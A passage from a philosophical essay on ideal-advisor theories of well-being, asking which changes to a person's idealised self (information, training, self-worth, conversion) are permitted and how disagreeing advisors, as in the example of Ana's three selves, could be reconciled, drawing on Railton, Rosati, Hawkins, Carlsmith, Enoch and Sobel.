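Philosophers call theories like Christman's and Frankfurt's *procedural*, or value-neutral. On these theories, a person can be autonomous whatever she values, as long as her values have the right history or the right relation to her other attitudes. *Substantive*, or value-laden, theories add a requirement about values themselves. For instance, they may require a person to value herself, or to be able to recognise what really matters.

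The two sides disagree about Hill's Deferential Wife, who is glad and proud to serve her husband. According to Knutzen, Gerald Dworkin's view counts her as autonomous because she freely chooses to defer, while Paul Benson's and Andrea Westlund's views treat her subservience as a defect in her autonomy, even though nobody imposes it on her. Knutzen mentions in Dworkin's favour that her autonomy, if intact, would explain why outsiders should not step in to protect her as they should protect a slave. This may be a good reason for courts and hospitals to use an undemanding notion of autonomy. It is less relevant to a theory of well-being, because we can think someone's life is going badly without thinking anyone may interfere.

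*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* criticises the dominant procedural theories for putting too much weight on reflection. It argues that minimal standards of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while more robust standards exclude people who seem autonomous. It concludes that no procedure of reflection makes anyone autonomous, and that autonomous actions come from a person's substantive commitments, through what she cares about. This may be true of autonomy, but it offers little help with Quoyle, because he cares deeply about Petal Bear.

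### Trained abilities

Knutzen also thinks that purely procedural theories face serious objections. On his *reason-first* account, persons are agents who can recognise truths about what is valuable and act on them, and this ability matters more than whether their attitudes are authentically their own. He observes that philosophers have developed similar views much further for moral responsibility than for personal autonomy.

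A theorist who adopted this idea could train A+ in imagination, critical reflection and responsiveness to reasons. People can be good at imagining other lives or finding gaps in an argument, whatever they value. With such training, the wife's idealised self might ask why the men in her community never go hungry and find the usual answers weak. But she might instead become a learned defender of obedience, as many highly trained theologians have, because skill in criticising arguments does not determine which premises she will accept.

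Responsiveness to reasons helps more, because it is an ability to get things right. If the wife has good reason to leave, an idealised self who responds to reasons will recognise this and want her to go. But the theorist then has to establish whether she has good reason to leave. Presumably the reason would be that leaving is better for her, and what is better for her is what he was trying to define. He could avoid the circle by counting only other kinds of reasons, such as moral reasons and reasons for belief, but it is not clear that A+ could work out from these how much the wife's health matters compared with what she sees as her duty.

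Quoyle's abilities already seem adequate in most respects. He can follow an argument, and he knows how Petal Bear treats him. But he does not regard the theft of his money as much of a reason to lock the door. Training that made him see the theft as a stronger reason would have to give him some self-respect.

### Self-worth and self-trust

In *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994), Benson argued that free agency requires a certain attitude to oneself. He adapted the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband makes his wife doubt her own sanity. In Benson's version, the husband is a well-meaning doctor who believes, based on the medical science of the time, that her excitability is a symptom of serious mental illness. She trusts him and the science, so she stops regarding herself as competent to answer for what she does. Benson thinks this makes her less free, although nobody has tried to manipulate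 her and her reasoning is sound given what she believes.

Full information would correct the medical mistake but, as with Celie, correcting the belief might not restore the attitude. Hawkins concludes from such cases that if information, authenticity and the absence of mental illness do not together prevent low self-esteem, the theorist apparently has to include a reasonable level of self-esteem in the description of A+.

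Adding self-worth works well for Celie and Quoyle. A Celie+ who thought Celie mattered would want her to leave, and Quoyle+ would probably want the lock changed. But it may not change the advice for the dominated wife, who could be proud of how well she plays her part and think herself worth as much as any man. She goes hungry because she believes a good woman eats last. More self-worth would change the advice only if it included the belief that her own health matters as much as her husband's, and that belief is one of the things in dispute.

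We also need to decide how much self-esteem is reasonable. Celie has too little, but too much could be just as damaging. An idealised self who was sure he deserved constant admiration would give bad advice about friendship. Self-trust can also be too low or too high. A woman needs enough of it to disagree with her husband, but not so much that she ignores her doctor.

Hawkins argues that we cannot find the right level of self-esteem without relying on prior judgements about which choices are good. We form our ideas of healthy self-esteem largely by watching how people with different amounts of it choose. If someone keeps making choices that seem bad for her, we tend to conclude that her self-esteem is too low. So people who disagree about which choices are good will also disagree about the right level, even if nearly everyone agrees that extremely low self-esteem is bad. Hawkins also doubts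 that the importance of self-esteem for judging one's good is as widely accepted as that of information and rationality.

Psychologists could measure how much self-esteem goes with accurate predictions about one's own abilities, but that would not settle how much the idealised self should have. Celie+ already knows all about Celie's abilities and may still think that Celie does not matter. Psychologists could also measure how much self-esteem goes with satisfaction later in life, but Sen distrusted satisfaction as a measure because deprived people learn to be satisfied with little. Anyone who chose it as the standard would already have taken a position on what makes a life go well.

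### Schooling and indoctrination

The rules can also classify similar-looking changes differently. Suppose a theorist can give the wife's idealised self five years at an ordinary secondary school or five more years at the school for subservience. At both schools, adults she trusts teach her, praise some answers and discourage others, and her values may change.

Under the facts-only rule, only the truths each school teaches matter, and the theorist could give these to A+ directly. The rule is neutral between the schools, but it leaves out anything teachers and friends might do for a pupil's confidence. To apply the history rule to a future change, we would ask whether the wife would resist the change if she understood it. She might dread a school where girls argue with boys, and gladly return to the one she knew. The endorsement rule does not distinguish the schools, because graduates of both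 would probably approve of what they had become. The self-worth rule may not distinguish them either, since a school for subservience could be very good at making obedient girls proud of themselves.

The abilities rule does better, because a good school leaves its pupils more able to find fault with what it taught them, while indoctrination leaves them less able. This difference does not depend on what is taught. A teacher could teach obedience without indoctrinating anyone if he gave reasons for it, answered objections, and let his pupils meet people who disagreed. He could also indoctrinate a class while teaching free thought, if he ridiculed every religious pupil into silence.

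People who value unquestioning faith will not agree that a greater ability to doubt is an improvement. Hawkins notes that many non-liberals, and many people from non-Western cultures, are suspicious of the values called "autonomy". She thinks that authenticity probably has the widest appeal of these. A theorist who uses the abilities rule must assume that being able to question one's values is better than being unable to, but need not assume that independence is better than obedience.

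### Conversion, therapy and drugs

Religious conversion raises the question of whether A+ has improved or only become somebody else. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* considers a philosopher who could turn into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. Either change would replace the concerns that make him who he is, and he could not identify with the resulting person. The essay concludes that we must assess his well-being from a perspective he could occupy while remaining himself. This distinguishes correcting a person from replacing him by how deep the change goes, without assuming that monks live better than neo-Nazis.

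But this protects bad values as well as good ones. A neo-Nazi who became a gentle monk would also have replaced his core, and Quoyle might replace his if he stopped despising himself. According to the essay, there is probably no sharp line between the core and the periphery, so some changes will be hard to classify.

A deep change may still leave much of a person in place. Rosati gives the example of a man, called Randy in the essay, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's principles of selfishness. He has trouble keeping friends, others find him rude and dogmatic, and he would like to be less isolated. If he values friendship deeply too, his core contains a conflict, and he can use the rest of it to decide what to change, as sailors might rebuild a ship while sailing in it. Celie hates the beatings and Quoyle longs for love, so they also have something of their own to start from.

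Permitting a deep change if something the person already cares about favours it seems to permit too much. A lonely young man who wants to belong somewhere might join a neo-Nazi group and find belonging there. The essay gives a similar example, in which someone who wants a minor political career could get one by converting to extreme racism and rising in the Ku Klux Klan. It would be intolerable to conclude that this would benefit everyone with small political ambitions. A theorist could instead permit only the changes that *we* regard as improvements, but then our own values would decide the matter.

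Other rules depend on different features of a conversion. On the facts-only rule, A+ should acquire the faith if it is true, so the theorist would first have to decide whether it is. On the abilities rule, a convert who studied for years and still asks questions may count as more autonomous, while one who submitted to a preacher's authority may count as less, even if they now attend the same church. The endorsement rule would probably treat them alike, since both are glad to believe. The history rule depends on whether each would have resisted his conversion if he had been paying attention to how it happened, and a man in despair might have welcomed the preacher even then.

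Suppose Quoyle could become less sensitive to rejection either by taking a drug or by talking to a therapist for two years. On the self-worth rule, the choice makes no difference if he ends up with the same attitude to himself. The endorsement rule also allows both if he wants the change. The history rule seems to count against the drug because it works without his reflecting on it, but he might have thought carefully before asking his doctor to prescribe it. The facts-only rule excludes both, apart from anything true that he learns in therapy.

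The abilities rule seems to favour therapy, which may teach Quoyle to notice when he is mistaking a stranger's bad mood for contempt, a skill he can use again. But fear can stop people from using abilities they already have, so a drug that calmed Quoyle might let him think about Petal Bear more clearly than he ever had. The theorist would need to look at what Quoyle can do afterwards, whichever method he used. The drug would also alter a trait Quoyle was born with, but most people would still think it had helped him.

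A different drug could make Quoyle cheerful about Petal Bear's thefts. He would report high self-esteem and might endorse the change. We could say this was not real self-worth, because a man with real self-worth would mind being robbed, but then we would again be judging the attitude by the choices that go with it.

None of the rules can distinguish enriching a person's values from replacing them in all these cases without assuming which attitudes are better. The abilities rule comes closest, because it can favour a way of holding values without favouring particular values. But it does this only if the theorist leaves out responsiveness to genuine reasons.

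### Autonomous advice to live obediently

This assumption need not favour independent lives over obedient ones, because judging a life well can require different things from living well. Lonnie+ has to understand dehydration to advise Lonnie to drink, but Lonnie can benefit from drinking without understanding it. Similarly, A+ may have to be able to question every value in order to judge A's life, and may then conclude that A would be happiest in a convent, or in a village where people rarely question their values.

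The distinction is clearest for people who cannot be autonomous. Someone with severe dementia cannot examine or revise her values, but she can have good days and bad ones, and an advisor who could think critically about her care would help her more than one who could not. Hawkins makes a similar distinction about self-worth. She thinks it contributes to well-being directly, by making people feel better, and also helps them judge their own lives well. A theorist could accept that self-worth and autonomy improve judgement without holding that either is part of everyone's good.

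Veltman and Piper report that some philosophers regard autonomy as one of the goods a person needs to flourish. That claim needs its own argument. It gets some support from people's resentment of others running their lives, but some people are relieved to hand over decisions. Knutzen connects the value of autonomy with the dignity of persons, but a person could have a dignified life that was not especially good for her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly distinguishes how well a life goes for someone from how worthwhile it is. A complacent bigot may be better off than a reformer who lives in constant conflict, though the reformer's life is more admirable.

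In practice, it may be hard to make A+ an autonomous judge without also making her an advocate of autonomy. People who learn to question their upbringing usually come to value doing so. If the wife's idealised self learns to argue at school, she may want the wife to leave because she can now see what is wrong with the wife's life, or because she has picked up her teachers' dislike of obedience.

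## What if different permitted changes lead to different advice?

A rule about permitted changes rarely picks out a single idealised self. The abilities rule, for example, lets A+ learn to reflect critically, but a person can learn that in a law school or in a monastery, and may form different opinions about how to live in each. If the rule permits both, one person has several advisors, and they may disagree.

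### Ana's three advisors

Suppose Ana is nineteen and lives in a mountain village. She can stay and take over her aunt's weaving workshop, or leave to study in the city. A theorist permits three idealised versions of her, all with full information. The first has only that information. The second has also had everything a year in a city would give her. The third has also had reflective training in her own tradition, from village elders who argue about what the customs are for and expect their pupils to object. Each version rates, out of ten, how good each life would be for the actual Ana.

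| Idealised self | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 6 | 5 |
| Facts plus a year in a city | 2 | 9 |
| Facts plus reflective training in her tradition | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 20 |

Two of the three selves prefer staying, so staying wins a majority vote. Leaving has the higher total, because the city self prefers it by seven points and the others each prefer staying by only one. If the theorist requires all three to agree, there is no verdict.

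Majority voting ignores how strongly each self feels. Its result also depends on how the theorist counts the selves. Suppose he replaces the city self with three selves who each spent the year in a different city and came to the same view. Leaving then wins by three votes to two, though nothing about Ana has changed.

Totals take strength into account, but they assume that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. Perhaps the city has only made Ana+ more emphatic. If one of her points is worth a quarter of anyone else's, her ratings shrink to 0.5 and 2.25, and staying has the higher total, 13.5 to 13.25. Leaving has the higher total only if one of her points is worth more than two-sevenths of one of theirs.

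The selves need not share a scale just because they are all versions of Ana. They care about different things, so converting one self's ratings into another's would require a view of Ana's good that belonged to none of them, and there is no such view on an ideal-advisor account.

The theorist could instead stretch each self's ratings so that her worst option counts as 0 and her best as 1. With two options, this gives the same result as a majority vote. But suppose Ana could also work in a nearby mine, which all three selves rate at 0. Staying now scores 2.22 (1 + 0.22 + 1) and leaving scores 2.69 (0.83 + 1 + 0.86). Adding the mine changes the result from staying to leaving, even though no self recommends the mine.

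Unanimity requires no common scale, and the number of selves who hold the same view does not matter. It also ranks the mine last, since all three selves rate it below both other lives. But the selves will agree about less as the theorist permits more of them.

### The order of the changes

The theorist might avoid a vote by giving a single Ana+ both the year in the city and the training. He then has to decide which comes first. If she goes to the city first, she may arrive at the elders' house used to choosing her own friends, and find their defence of the customs ingenious but weak. She might give staying a 3 and leaving an 8. If she studies with the elders first, she may be struck by how few people in the city know their neighbours, and might give staying an 8 and leaving a 5. Both versions of Ana+ have the same facts and the same two kinds of experience. They disagree because the earlier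 change altered the standards each applied during the later one.

Railton's extrapolation from A to A+ works only if the order of the changes makes no difference. Ten changes can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Most of these may well lead to the same advice, but where they don't, the theorist needs a reason to prefer one. He might follow the order in which such things usually happen, so that Ana absorbs her tradition as a child and sees the city later. That seems reasonable for Ana, but the usual order is the problem for Celie, who learned what to think of herself from her stepfather long before she met Shug.

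### Too many good options

*Rational underdetermination* occurs when a person's reasons do not settle what to do. Philosophers usually consider it a problem for objectivists, who recognise many valuable things and have no obvious way to compare them. Joshua Gert has suggested that subjectivists should have less trouble, because a person's desires can more plausibly all be compared by their strength.

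Idealisation makes this less likely. It removes some options, such as drinking petrol that one has mistaken for gin, but it also adds others, since A+ can recommend things that A has never heard of. Suppose a woman wants above all to protect the environment, and also wants good friends and interesting work. Her idealised self could recommend life as a marine biologist or as a banker who invests in green technology. It could also recommend life as a violent saboteur, if she would love the planning, the sense of purpose and her devoted comrades. Unlike an objectivist, a subjectivist about well-being cannot easily appeal to independent reasons against violence, and Railton in particular allows that morally bad things may be good for someone.

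Perhaps one idealised self could appreciate all these lives, but she might rate several of them equally. If no single self could appreciate them all, the woman has several idealised selves, and the biologist will be horrified by the saboteur, who will despise the biologist's comfortable life. In both cases, the question of which life would be best for her has no answer.

One solution is to have all the idealised selves vote, and to say that the actual person should do whatever wins. The selves could also rank the options, with more points for higher places. Under the median voter theorem, extreme views would cancel out and leave something moderate, but the theorem requires options that lie along a single line, and it is hard to see how banking, marine biology and sabotage could be ordered that way. Kenneth Arrow also proved that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can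 meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Some voting procedure might still be good enough.

A more serious objection is that the result may mean nothing to the person herself. Ana could hardly ever work out how her idealised selves would vote. Even if she learned that staying had won by two votes to one, she might not care, especially if the two selves who favoured staying had incompatible reasons. Subjectivism was attractive partly because it kept a person's good close to what could move her.

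### Letting the actual person choose

The alternative is a *trusteeship* solution, in which the self that counts is the idealised self Ana would choose to be if she knew about them all. She should do what that self would want. That self acts as a trustee, looking after Ana's interests by its own judgement rather than just following her present wishes. If Ana looked at the three and thought the city self was the person she had always hoped to become, she should leave. People already think a little like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a job because they would not like the person it would make them.

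It may seem perverse to let A make the final choice, since A's ignorance and confusion were the reason for consulting A+. The reply is that A chooses only among fully informed and coherent selves, so any choice is acceptable. This is convincing for Ana, whose three selves all seem sensible, but not for the dominated wife, who would choose the self who shares her belief in obedience. The reply assumes that the rule has already excluded every bad advisor, which is not true in the hard cases.

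The solution also requires a definite fact about whom A would choose. Ana might choose the city self on the day after a quarrel with her aunt, and the facts-only self a week later. The theorist could ask what she would choose in a calm mood, but that is a further idealisation that also has to be justified.

Rosati made the actual person's attitudes part of a condition on any idealisation in *Internalism and the Good for a Person*, published in 1996. She called her view *two-tier internalism*. On this view, something can be good for a person only if there are conditions that meet both of these requirements:

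1. Under those conditions, and thinking of herself as about to take up her actual position, the person would care about the thing for her actual self.
2. What she would care about for her actual self under those conditions is something she would care about under ordinary optimal conditions, for instance when she is calm and not overlooking readily available information.

The second requirement means that the conditions of idealisation must matter to the person. Ana, thinking calmly, would not care what she would want under hypnosis, so a hypnotised Ana cannot be her advisor. This requirement explains why idealisation should have any authority for her, which Railton's list of improvements does not explain by itself. But it does not determine which of her three selves should advise her, since she might well care what each of them would want. It may also exclude useful advisors, since the dominated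 wife could be calm and still not care what she would want after five years at a school where girls argue with boys.

### Who makes the choice?

Suppose Ana must choose which changes her advisor undergoes. She has never been to a city, and what she knows of cities comes mostly from her aunt's stories about thieves. If she chooses on that basis, she will probably reject the year in the city, and her ignorance will still affect the advice by determining who the advisor is.

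The theorist could require Ana's choice to be informed, but then we have to ask which informed Ana makes it. The facts-only self might choose the training, while the city self might choose the city because she has seen what it did for her. To decide between them, we would need another informed choice about which self should choose, and we would have to ask again which Ana makes that one.

*Well-being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar difficulty with using preferences to break ties. If what is better for someone depends on what they prefer, and their preferences change, we still have to decide which preference should break the tie. The same problem arises with Ana's three selves, since each would break the tie in favour of the life she already recommends.

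Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions would end the regress, because a person can be in them without any idealised self having to approve. This is roughly where people stop in practice, after sleeping on a decision and asking a few friends. But someone can be calm and well informed by ordinary standards and still have Quoyle's opinion of himself. A theorist who stops there has to accept that some of A's defects will influence the choice of A+.

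### Carlsmith on idealised values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate the selves they would become in idealised conditions, and that they have to create themselves actively, often in the here and now. He is writing about everything a person should value, but his argument also applies to well-being.

He asks what could make one procedure of idealisation the right one, and begins with facts about the world. Full information seems the best candidate, because it includes every such fact. But it mainly corrects mistakes about means and, as with the dominated wife, may not resolve a conflict between ultimate values. A theorist who adds empathy or a calm mood is choosing traits that he values, and the facts do not establish that calm is preferable to passion.

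He then considers the person's own attitudes to idealisation. People may be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what they want. It is also unclear why their views about reflection should overrule the rest of their values. Someone who favours a method of reflection may reasonably have second thoughts if it would make him give up something he cherishes. If his present view of the method determined whether it was the right one, he could not be wrong about it.

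The remaining possibility is to choose the procedure by appeal to idealised attitudes. This is either circular or too easy to satisfy, since many procedures would produce someone who approved of them. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that afterwards he would be glad he had read it. He cannot tell from his later gratitude whether the book would teach him something or brainwash him.

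This argument does not show that all procedures are equally good. Different procedures might converge, and Carlsmith allows that this would remove much of the difficulty. Whether they would converge is partly an empirical question, and no one has carried out the procedures to check. He also thinks that convergence would not bind anyone. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to accept that self's authority.

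An ideal-advisor theorist can hardly accept this answer as it stands. If A's good is whatever A+ would want for him, A doesn't change what his good is by refusing to pursue it. Carlsmith's view fits better with treating idealised selves as advisors in the ordinary sense, whom a person may consult and sometimes ignore.

### An advisor who has changed too much

The friend's distress also raises the question of how much A+ can differ from A before A has reason to stop listening. Rosati's authority objection is that a person may not share the concerns of her fully informed self, or may not care what those concerns are. Norlin gives the example of someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. Murphy compares the objection to a familiar complaint about Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people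 does not bind real ones.

The pie is an easy case for Railton, since an advisor who knew that the actual woman hated chocolate would not order it for her. The objection is more serious when the advisor has gained a capacity that the person lacks. The tactless woman who points out her friends' faults might understand why her empathetic advisor wants her to stop, but not see why her friends' feelings should matter to her. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted. But the answer would not settle whether they *should* care, because people can ignore good advice.

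Rosati had objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are already part of a person's motivation. If the tactless woman already has an ideal of being a good friend, her advisor's empathy serves something she cares about. Beaulieu adds that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial.

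The point about ideals works for anyone who has the relevant ideal. It applies to the tactless woman, and to Ana if she has always admired educated people. It is weaker for the dominated wife, whose ideal is to be obedient. The claim that the changes are beneficial is harder to use, because the account is supposed to explain what benefits a person. It is not obvious that A benefits if A+ is better only in knowing more, and if A+ is better in some other way, the theorist needs a standard for judging that improvement.

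Carlsmith imagines a much more distant advisor, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, but it cannot explain why, except that the result is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. He cannot tell whether the huge mind has seen something precious that he cannot see or has become a stranger to him.

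A natural response is to choose the idealised self who is closest to A. Ana would then follow her facts-only self and stay. But how to measure closeness is unclear. The theorist could count how many of A's values survive, or give more weight to those that A holds most strongly or has held longest, and these methods may pick out different selves. Closeness is also a poor guide for people whose values are the problem, such as Quoyle, whose closest idealised self still adores Petal Bear.

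### Better off dead?

An advisor who differs greatly from the actual self can have distorted judgement as well as weaker authority. This may be why Sobel's idealised self could think the actual self better off dead. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the LessWrong summary by crazy88 and a co-author, says the idealised self may have known such perfection that the actual self seems hopelessly limited. Someone who has grasped all of science and felt every pleasure might see an ordinary man's evenings in front of the television as we would see severe brain damage. This case does not require A to start with any unusual wish, unlike the earlier case of the man who would rather die than decline.

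A commenter on the summary traces the problem to how people judge losses. Experiments suggest that people feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Because A+ starts from a much higher position, he sees A's life as an enormous loss. The commenter would have A+ judge outcomes in themselves, rather than as gains or losses, and draw on his knowledge of how A would feel. A+ would then see that a better job or a new friend would delight A.

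Another commenter argues that an advisor who found A's life so poor would want to raise A to his own level rather than kill him. This reply does not help Railton, because A+ is imaginary and has to advise A in A's real circumstances, where no such improvement is available.

The proposal to judge outcomes is better because it removes one known source of distortion and fits Railton's instruction to consider A's own condition. But A+ still has to decide how much A's feelings count. If he relies on them completely, he will be too easily satisfied on behalf of someone like Sen's hopeless beggar. If he relies on his own higher standards, he may despise a good life. An advisor between these extremes would probably give sensible advice in most cases, but the idea of full information doesn't determine where between them he should be.

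### When there is no answer

Some questions about a person's good may have no exact answer. In the discussion below *Against utilitarianism*, a commenter points out that a good definition of baldness should not call one man bald and another not bald when they have almost the same amount of hair. He thinks the same about well-being. If some well-informed versions of him would recommend one life and some another, it seems reasonable to conclude that the two lives are incomparable.

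This is plausible for Ana. She could have a good life as a weaver near her family or as a student in the city, and there may be no fact about which is better for her. That wouldn't mean the lives are exactly equal. Suppose the university offers her a small grant, and each self raises her rating of leaving by half a point, to 5.5, 9.5 and 6.5. The facts-only self and the trained self still prefer staying, so the three still disagree. If the lives had been exactly equal, the grant should have made leaving better.

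Ana still has to choose between two incomparable lives. Tossing a coin seems a frivolous way to do it, though it would be sensible for choosing between two breakfast cereals. Carlsmith's idea that some choices create a self may help. Ana could decide to become a scholar and build her life around that decision, without having discovered that it was the better option. Neither that choice nor staying would be a mistake.

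The lack of an answer is harder to accept when it depends on how the theorist set up the example. If leaving wins when he includes three city selves and loses when he includes one, the uncertainty comes from how he counts them, not from Ana's situation. The same is true if the verdict depends on an order of changes he picked arbitrarily. He could try several reasonable ways of counting and ordering, and accept only the verdicts that hold under all of them. That would rule out the mine and leave the choice between the workshop and the university open, which seems right.

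The view that two lives are incomparable when permitted selves disagree about them would give a much worse result for Celie. Suppose a rule permits both a Celie+ who has befriended Shug and wants Celie to leave, and a Celie+ who has spent more years with Mr. — and wants her to stay. On this view, leaving is no better for Celie than staying to be beaten, which hardly anyone would believe.

We accept the disagreement about Ana but not the one about Celie, because both of Ana's options look like decent lives and one of Celie's is terrible. A theorist who relies on this difference already has an opinion, not derived from people's idealised selves, about which lives are good for them.

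## Does choosing the changes turn the account into an objective theory?

A theorist may be sure, before considering what any version of Celie would want, that her life with Mr. — is bad for her, and permit only the changes that lead Celie+ to agree. He can still define Celie's good as what Celie+ would want for her. But he seems to have known what was good for Celie before he applied that definition, which is odd for a subjectivist.

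### Three tests

Someone who accuses him of having become an objectivist could mean that he fails any of these tests:

- *Grounding*: do A+'s attitudes make things good for A, or do they only detect what is good for him already?
- *Neutrality*: can the theorist state and defend his rule for permitted changes without relying on claims about which lives are good?
- *Acceptance*: could A, as he actually is, accept the rule as a way of improving his judgement?

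Sobel thinks that grounding defines subjectivism, so a person's desires must make things good for her. Even a perfect match between her desires and her good would not be enough, because something else might explain the match, just as a weather forecaster who was never wrong would still not make it rain. A subjectivist needs A+'s wishes to make things good for A, in the way that a boat owner's choice of a name makes it the boat's name.

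Hawkins finds two constraints in the most popular subjective theories. The first, which corresponds to neutrality, is that the theorist should not stipulate which values belong in a good life. The second, which corresponds to acceptance, is that the person herself should regard the conditions of idealisation as authoritative. Hawkins thinks the best way to secure the person's agreement is to choose conditions that are general and as neutral as possible, which may be why people tend to treat the two constraints as one.

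A person can reject a change that involves no claim about which lives are good, and accept one that does. If the theorist gave A+ a drug that randomly reshuffled his values, the theorist would make no claim about which lives are good, but nobody would accept the change as an improvement. Hawkins describes Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud would presumably be glad to accept a rule that made Maud+ more devout, though the rule would depend on a claim about how people should live.

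A theorist could also choose a rule for which changes count because of his views about good lives, and still hold that the resulting attitudes make things good. Similarly, a country's founders might choose a voting system because they expect it to keep extremists out of power. Their reason is not neutral, but the votes still make the winner president.

The table applies the tests to the five rules about permitted changes.

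| Rule | Could A+'s attitudes make things good? | Is the rule neutral about good lives? | Could A accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Yes | Yes | Almost anyone could |
| History | Yes | Yes, if only A's own resistance counts | Probably |
| Endorsement | Yes | Yes | Probably, since it follows A's own attitudes |
| Abilities | Yes, unless A+ responds to reasons about A's good | Yes, with the same exception | The dominated wife might not |
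| Self-worth | Yes | Not if good choices are the measure of reasonable self-worth | Quoyle might, Celie might not |

The answers about grounding hardly vary with the rule for choosing changes, because a theorist can combine almost any rule with the claim that the resulting attitudes make things good. The exception is an A+ who responds to reasons about A's good. If the dominated wife's idealised self wants her to leave because it correctly sees that leaving is better for her, then leaving was already better before the idealised self formed that wish.

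Complete neutrality is probably impossible. Hawkins points out that information and rationality are values too, though epistemic ones that a person can accept without any particular view about how to live. The abilities rule requires the further assumption that it is better to be able to question one's values.

People differ in what they would accept. Quoyle might be glad to think better of himself, while Celie might regard a higher opinion of herself as a mistake. Hawkins argues that no conditions would satisfy everyone. Rosati's two-tier internalism requires people to care what they would want under ideal conditions. But people disagree about which conditions are ideal, and many trust judgements that they or others make with little information. So even if some conditions reliably revealed what was good for people, not everyone would care what they would want under them.

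A thoroughly subjectivist rule can still lead to terrible advice. The endorsement rule does as well as any on these tests, but under it the dominated wife's idealised self wants her to stay and go hungry.

### Thin and rich idealisations

The theorist therefore faces a dilemma. A *thin* idealisation adds little besides information and good reasoning. It preserves the person's authority over her own good but leaves defective values in place. A *rich* idealisation also adds qualities such as self-worth and critical ability. It can remove the defective values, but perhaps only because the theorist has already judged them bad.

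Carlsmith lists some of the things philosophers have put into the idealisation, including information and vivid acquaintance with the facts, as well as arbitrary degrees of intelligence, will-power, dispassion, empathy "and other desired traits". If A is the one who desires these traits, his defects will influence the choice, but if the theorist is, A may fairly ask why the theorist's preferences should determine what is good for him.

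Suppose a theorist measures self-esteem with a questionnaire scored out of 100. With a score of 10, Quoyle+ wants Quoyle to settle for Petal Bear's visits. With 50, Quoyle+ wants him to change the lock, and with 95, to drop anyone who criticises him. The theorist sets the advisor's score at 50. His definition is not circular, since it mentions only a number. But if he chose 50 only because he already believed that Quoyle ought to change the lock, the number adds nothing to that belief.

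It does not follow that he is an objectivist. Linguists know that certain sentences are ungrammatical long before they can state the rule that excludes them, even though speakers' habits make those sentences ungrammatical. A subjectivist could likewise be sure that Celie should leave, and treat this as evidence about which of her actual or hypothetical attitudes determine her good. Sobel denies that taking a theory's results into account requires an independent standard, though he does not argue the point at length.

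But a linguist's rule is useful because it also explains why many other sentences are right or wrong. Similarly, the theorist needs a reason for giving Quoyle+ more self-esteem that would make sense to someone who had no opinion about Petal Bear.

Even a thin idealisation may have a drawback. Loeb thinks full-information theories are appealing because we can imagine ourselves with perfect knowledge but "with our underlying motivational natures intact". He argues that Brandt's theory does not adequately allow for people's mistakes about their own good. He thinks Railton's theory does better, but only by using an idealisation that undermines Railton's internalism, the demand that a person's good engage him.

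This could happen because Railton's A+ has far greater powers than A. Murphy also points out that, of Railton, Brandt and Sidgwick, only Railton uses second-order desires, which here are desires about what A should want. So A+ might want A to want something that A never comes to want.

The most damaging result would be the one Hawkins describes, in which a person gets exactly what her informed self wanted for her but never finds any value in it. Hawkins observes that supporters and critics of full-information theories seem to agree that such a theory would fail if it allowed this, and disagree only about whether it does.

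Railton can reply that A+ knows how A will react, and would hardly want A to have something that would never appeal to A. This is plausible as long as A+ cares about A's reactions. But nothing in the definition of A+ requires him to care, so Railton has to rely on what people are generally like. A theorist who makes A+ very different from A has less right to rely on this.

### Why idealise at all?

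In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that ordinary subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. Sobel, who replied to him, explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, a run-down watch would be as good as any other.

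Improving A's judgement makes sense for the same reason if there are independent facts about his good that he can get right or wrong. An objectivist can say there are such facts, but a subjectivist cannot, because he thinks A's desires are what make things good for A.

A subjectivist might answer that idealised desires give better results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs something more in its favour. The same objection applies to a self-esteem score of 50.

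A subjectivist might also appeal, as David Lewis did, to what people ordinarily do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more afterwards. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it helps them see a value that is already there.

Enoch concedes that a *revisionary* theorist may be able to justify idealising. Such a theorist admits that ordinary thought treats value as independent of us, and proposes to replace that notion of value with one that keeps most of its uses. As Sobel remarks, this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion, since Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their accounts in that spirit. Railton wanted to show how ethics could play its evaluative role within empirical theories. He wrote that he no more aimed to refute moral scepticism than naturalists about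 knowledge aim to refute Descartes's kind of scepticism.

A revisionary theorist still has to choose which changes to permit, and the choice depends on how he wants to use the notion of a person's good. A doctor who wants to respect her patients' decisions has reason to keep A+ close to A, while a charity deciding whether women like the dominated wife need its help has reason to allow larger changes. The theorist may therefore end up with more than one notion of a person's good.

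### Sobel's ice cream test

Sobel thinks that other subjectivists also have a good reason to idealise. He agrees that idealisation helps A+ get certain facts right, but these are facts about what the options would be *like*, not about how good they are.

He compares idealisation to a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester might make sure that the person is equally hungry for each flavour and cleanses his palate in between. She might also vary the order, so that the lingering taste of toothpaste does not spoil the same flavour every time. She can do all this double-blind, with no opinion about which flavour he ought to like best. Her aim is only to have him taste each flavour accurately, and his own liking then determines which is his favourite.

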